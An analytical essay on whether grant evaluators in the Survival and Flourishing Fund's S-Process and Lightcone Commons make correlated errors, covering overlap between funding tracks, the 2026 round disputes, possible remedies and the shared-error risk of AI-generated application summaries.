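According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the Freedom and Fairness Tracks began in 2024 with their own evaluators, chosen to focus on those values. In 2025 each of these tracks had three evaluators and the Main Track had six. All three tracks could consider the same applications, so comparing their choices gives a rough test of how recruiting different kinds of people affects funding decisions.

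The organisers later said the 2025 pool had about 120 applications. The Main Track funded 60 of them, the Freedom Track 71 and the Fairness Track 21. The table compares the tracks' overlap with the overlap expected if each had chosen at random.

| Pair of tracks | Grants both supported | Expected by chance | Grants with $50,000 or more from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and Freedom | 46 | 35.5 | 21 |
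| Freedom and Fairness | 15 | 12.4 | 1 |
| Main and Fairness | 12 | 10.5 | 3 |

Of the 86 recommended organisations, 55 had money from more than one track. A lot of overlap would be expected even if the tracks had chosen independently, because the Main and Freedom Tracks each supported at least half the pool. The correlation between those two tracks' yes-or-no decisions is about 0.36. Between the Main and Fairness Tracks it is only 0.07, so one track's choices are almost no help in predicting the other's. The Fairness Track spent 28% of its money on projects that no other track supported, compared with 18% for the Main Track and 14% for the Freedom Track.

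This is encouraging for recruiting from other circles, but SFF selected the evaluators for their values, not for their social distance from one another. The Freedom Track included Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known writer in the rationalist community. It directed $13.99m, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11m from all sources, so it was more like a second general panel than a specialist one. The Fairness Track's evaluators chose differently, perhaps because they wanted different things. Someone who cares more about inequality than extinction can fund different projects and still be just as wrong about which ones will succeed.

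All three tracks also depended on the same filter. SFF's regrantors, called speculators, had already approved nearly every application in the pool, so Fairness Track evaluators were choosing from projects that someone in SFF's existing network liked. Evaluators can now add an application without a speculator's approval if they assess it themselves, which partly fixes this.

The overlap figures are also imprecise. A contribution of $1,000 counts as support in the first column, and the evaluators in one track may give nothing to a project they like because another track has already funded it.

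In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give the Main Track by far the largest budget, $10–20m. The Main Track directed $13.49m and the Fairness Track $8.02m. The Freedom Track directed $31.22m, compared with an estimate of $2–4m. Tallinn and the second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, evidently trusted the specialised panels more than SFF had expected. These totals can't show whether the panels chose different projects.

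A panel can also attract money by agreeing with the funder. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, an appeal for applications, Main Track evaluator Shapira (2026) explains that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". A donor is entitled to set his own priorities, but they give evaluators with different backgrounds the same incentive to match them. If his priorities are mistaken, the evaluators who please him will share the mistake.

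### Trouble in the 2026 round

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of six Main Track evaluators in 2026, criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) before the round had finished. He likes the idea of evaluators competing to persuade the funders, so that several perspectives each get their best projects funded, but he thinks SFF carries it out badly. He guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money, which still leaves substantial room for improvement.

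Many of Stein-Perlman's complaints are about software bugs and slow decisions, but some are about how much independent judgment an application receives. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, and asked them to spend one hour glancing at 150–200 applications and rating their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. He thinks he read none in full. He also complains that many evaluators lacked experience or information, and that the work was poorly divided.

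Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which organises SFF's rounds. The organisers' reply corrected several points. Evaluators had to skim about 200 applications but form opinions on only 50, and they used the software to divide the work. The bug that stopped people from finishing the skim affected three applications and lasted less than a day after someone reported it. Speculators had approved over $8m in April and May for projects that needed money sooner. The organisers also argued that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort submissions.

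The reply answers part of the complaint about workload, but it also suggests that fewer evaluators judged each application than the size of the panel implies. If twelve evaluators each form opinions on 50 of 200 applications, an application gets three opinions on average. With an error correlation of 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, compared with 2.8 for all twelve. Evaluators could do more than the minimum. Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours but still felt "starved for time". He considers Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but remains positive about the process overall.

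Default settings in software can also lead evaluators to make the same error. SFF lets applicants ask for matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too, and evaluators have to set parameters for how valuable these pledges would be. Stein-Perlman expects that several evaluators left the parameters at their default values, which he thinks may be systematically wrong. These evaluators would then share an error even if they had never met and otherwise disagreed.

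In September, Ashkie acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some grants after evaluators recommended them, and that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had decided not to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC has named four of the nine organisations, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations in 2025.

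A final check of this kind can stop a harmful project that has one enthusiastic supporter, a case the S-Process alone handles badly. But SFC makes this check on every evaluator's projects, so any mistake it makes is shared across them, however varied the evaluators are.

### Lightcone Commons' rules

Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method with fewer obligations. When two evaluators or funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. This gives them less reason to pretend not to like a popular project, because waiting no longer leaves someone else to pay the full cost.

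All funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's ranking by default. A full ranking reveals more than a grant does because it shows which projects narrowly missed out and which came last. But an evaluator who arrives late can read everyone else's ranking before forming her own. The platform doesn't require her to record a private opinion first, so it offers little protection against an information cascade.

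Discussion is optional, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, as Mowshowitz plans to do. Specialists, like the reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, should understand their own areas better. But if only one specialist reads an application, no other evaluator's errors can offset hers.

Oliver Habryka can choose evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and funders can bring their own. The platform says its evaluators come from the network it built through earlier grantmaking and through running LessWrong and other projects. At least three of them also evaluated for SFF in 2026: Mowshowitz, Stein-Perlman and the blogger Scott Alexander, who announced his role in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Funders from outside these circles could therefore diversify the platform more by bringing an unfamiliar evaluator than by bringing money alone.

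Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. If funders sent the whole $45m expected in the first round through the fifteen confirmed evaluators, each would earn $60,000 on average. Evaluators earn this fee by winning a funder's trust, whether or not the projects they recommend succeed. The fee can reward originality, because a funder gains little from paying someone to recommend projects that others are already funding, but an evaluator whose opinions seem strange to every funder earns nothing.

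Mowshowitz worries that new donors will by default give much of their money to bureaucratic regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". The platform makes it easier for them to avoid giving all their money to one institution. But the judgments they rely on may still not be independent, because a busy newcomer may well follow the rankings of the same few famous people as everybody else.

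### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to collect each evaluator's scores privately before any discussion, then show funders both the original and revised scores. SFF already keeps each evaluator's initial and final inputs, but its evaluators can read one another's notes while they work, so even the initial inputs may reflect other evaluators' views.

Stein-Perlman gives an example of what private scores would preserve. One experienced evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m. After Stein-Perlman objected, the evaluator changed the curves for some applicants. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the original numbers made more sense in context. A funder with the original and revised curves could examine whether the discussion had corrected an error or led the evaluator to soften a real disagreement.

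Private scoring takes time because evaluators must assess projects before they can learn from colleagues who know them better. If each application needs three opinions, funders might also be tempted to skip private scoring for all but the largest grants. And private scoring only prevents evaluators from influencing one another during the round, so it doesn't remove the influence of essays they all read ten years ago.

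Recruiting outside the network could reduce those older shared errors. SFF looked for new people for 2026, partly by asking LessWrong readers to suggest candidates and networks. An open request reaches people whom Tallinn and his advisers don't know, but LessWrong readers are unlikely to suggest people from outside the rationalist community. Outsiders would also need training and time to learn who has done good work, and Stein-Perlman complains that SFF already gives new evaluators too little of both.

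The earlier calculation for adding an outsider assumed that a donor averages the estimates. In the S-Process an outsider spends her own budget, so averaging with other people's estimates doesn't reduce her mistakes. A funder could give her a small budget at first, or use her scores only in the Synthetic Mean until she has a track record.

When evaluators publish their reasons, they help later evaluators distinguish new evidence from repetition. Mowshowitz already publishes a long annual guide to nonprofits. But writing out reasons takes hours that evaluators say they don't have, and people may soften criticism of an applicant they expect to meet at a conference. Publishing only after a round ends would keep the reasons from influencing that round, but next year's evaluators would still read them, so a persuasive mistake could last for years.

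A programme could also reserve money for projects that only one evaluator backs. This would help projects the network overlooks, but also ones that everyone else rejected for good reason. The proportion of each depends on how many people assessed the projects. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and evaluators independently approve 30% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. If three evaluators assess a project and exactly one approves it, there is a 64% chance that it is good. If twelve assess it and exactly one approves, the chance is 16%.

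Shared errors would make the eleven refusals less informative, so the true figure would be higher than 16%. But a reserved budget still needs a record of who considered a project and declined it. Keeping that record takes work, and applicants may not want other funders to see it. Evaluators might also stop supporting a project so that a friend could claim the reserved money.

The most direct use of the theory would be to give more weight to evaluators whose judgments are less correlated with the others'. Suppose three evaluators are equally accurate, two have errors with a correlation of 0.6, and the third's errors are unrelated to theirs. The best weights are about 28% for each of the similar pair and 44% for the third. Compared with equal weights, these reduce the variance of the average by only about 5%, from 0.467 to 0.444 times the variance of a single evaluator's error.

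If the third evaluator's errors are actually 50% larger than the others', the same weights make the average worse, with a variance of 0.69 compared with 0.61 for equal weights. A programme that can't measure accuracy could easily lose more by overweighting an unreliable person than it gains from her independence. It would also have to judge duplication from people's rankings, and it can't distinguish shared errors from shared good judgment that way. Some evaluators will also exaggerate their disagreements once they know that being different earns them influence.

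The S-Process already adjusts a little for overlap between evaluators, without using a formula. Once an evaluator's favourite projects are fully funded, any more money allocated to her goes to projects she values less. A funder who sees this can allocate the money to another evaluator instead, which prevents duplicate spending but doesn't correct errors the evaluators share.

### When everyone uses the same AI tools

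AI tools can give evaluators from different social circles a common source of error. According to Stein-Perlman, evaluators in 2026 often worked from AI summaries because the applications were so long. The organisers disputed his claim that AI had named the applications, saying that staff had assigned the names by hand, but they did not dispute his claim about summaries. SFC also offered evaluators AI suggestions for improving their notes, based on a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful.

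Mowshowitz found the AI tools very helpful and wants better ones. Without summaries, an evaluator with more than 200 applications to consider might ignore most of them, so the tools may well make each person more accurate. But they can also make the group's errors more alike.

Suppose twelve evaluators read every application themselves, and each one's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is shared. If they all use the same AI summary, they make fewer careless mistakes, so the unshared variance falls from 0.7 to 0.5. But the summary sometimes omits or misstates something, which raises the shared variance from 0.3 to 0.5. Each evaluator is as accurate as before, so testing them individually would find no harm, but the variance of their average error rises from 0.36 to 0.54.

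Unusual projects are especially vulnerable to errors in a summary, which may describe a strange proposal as a weaker version of a familiar one and leave out the idea that makes it worth funding. If this happens to one unusual project in five and nobody then supports those projects, the programme loses a fifth of the unusual projects it would have funded, however many evaluators read the summaries.

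Letting evaluators choose their own AI systems would help only if the systems make different mistakes. Otherwise their agreement can be misleading, as it was in the simulated panels of *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Different systems may also omit similar things if evaluators give them the same instructions, such as a list of what SFF considers a good project.

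A programme could measure how much its summaries distort by having some evaluators score a random sample of applications from the full text and others score the same applications from summaries. If the summary readers agreed more with one another but less with the full-text readers, the summaries would probably be causing shared errors. SFF could also require at least one person to read each application in full before evaluators reject it. At half an hour per application, 200 applications would take 100 hours, or just over eight hours for each of twelve evaluators, which is more than a quarter of the time SFF officially asks of them.

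Shorter applications would reduce the need for summaries, but they could encourage the low-effort submissions that the organisers fear. Lightcone Commons requires applicants to answer only four questions, though it also gives its evaluators AI tools and a budget for using them.
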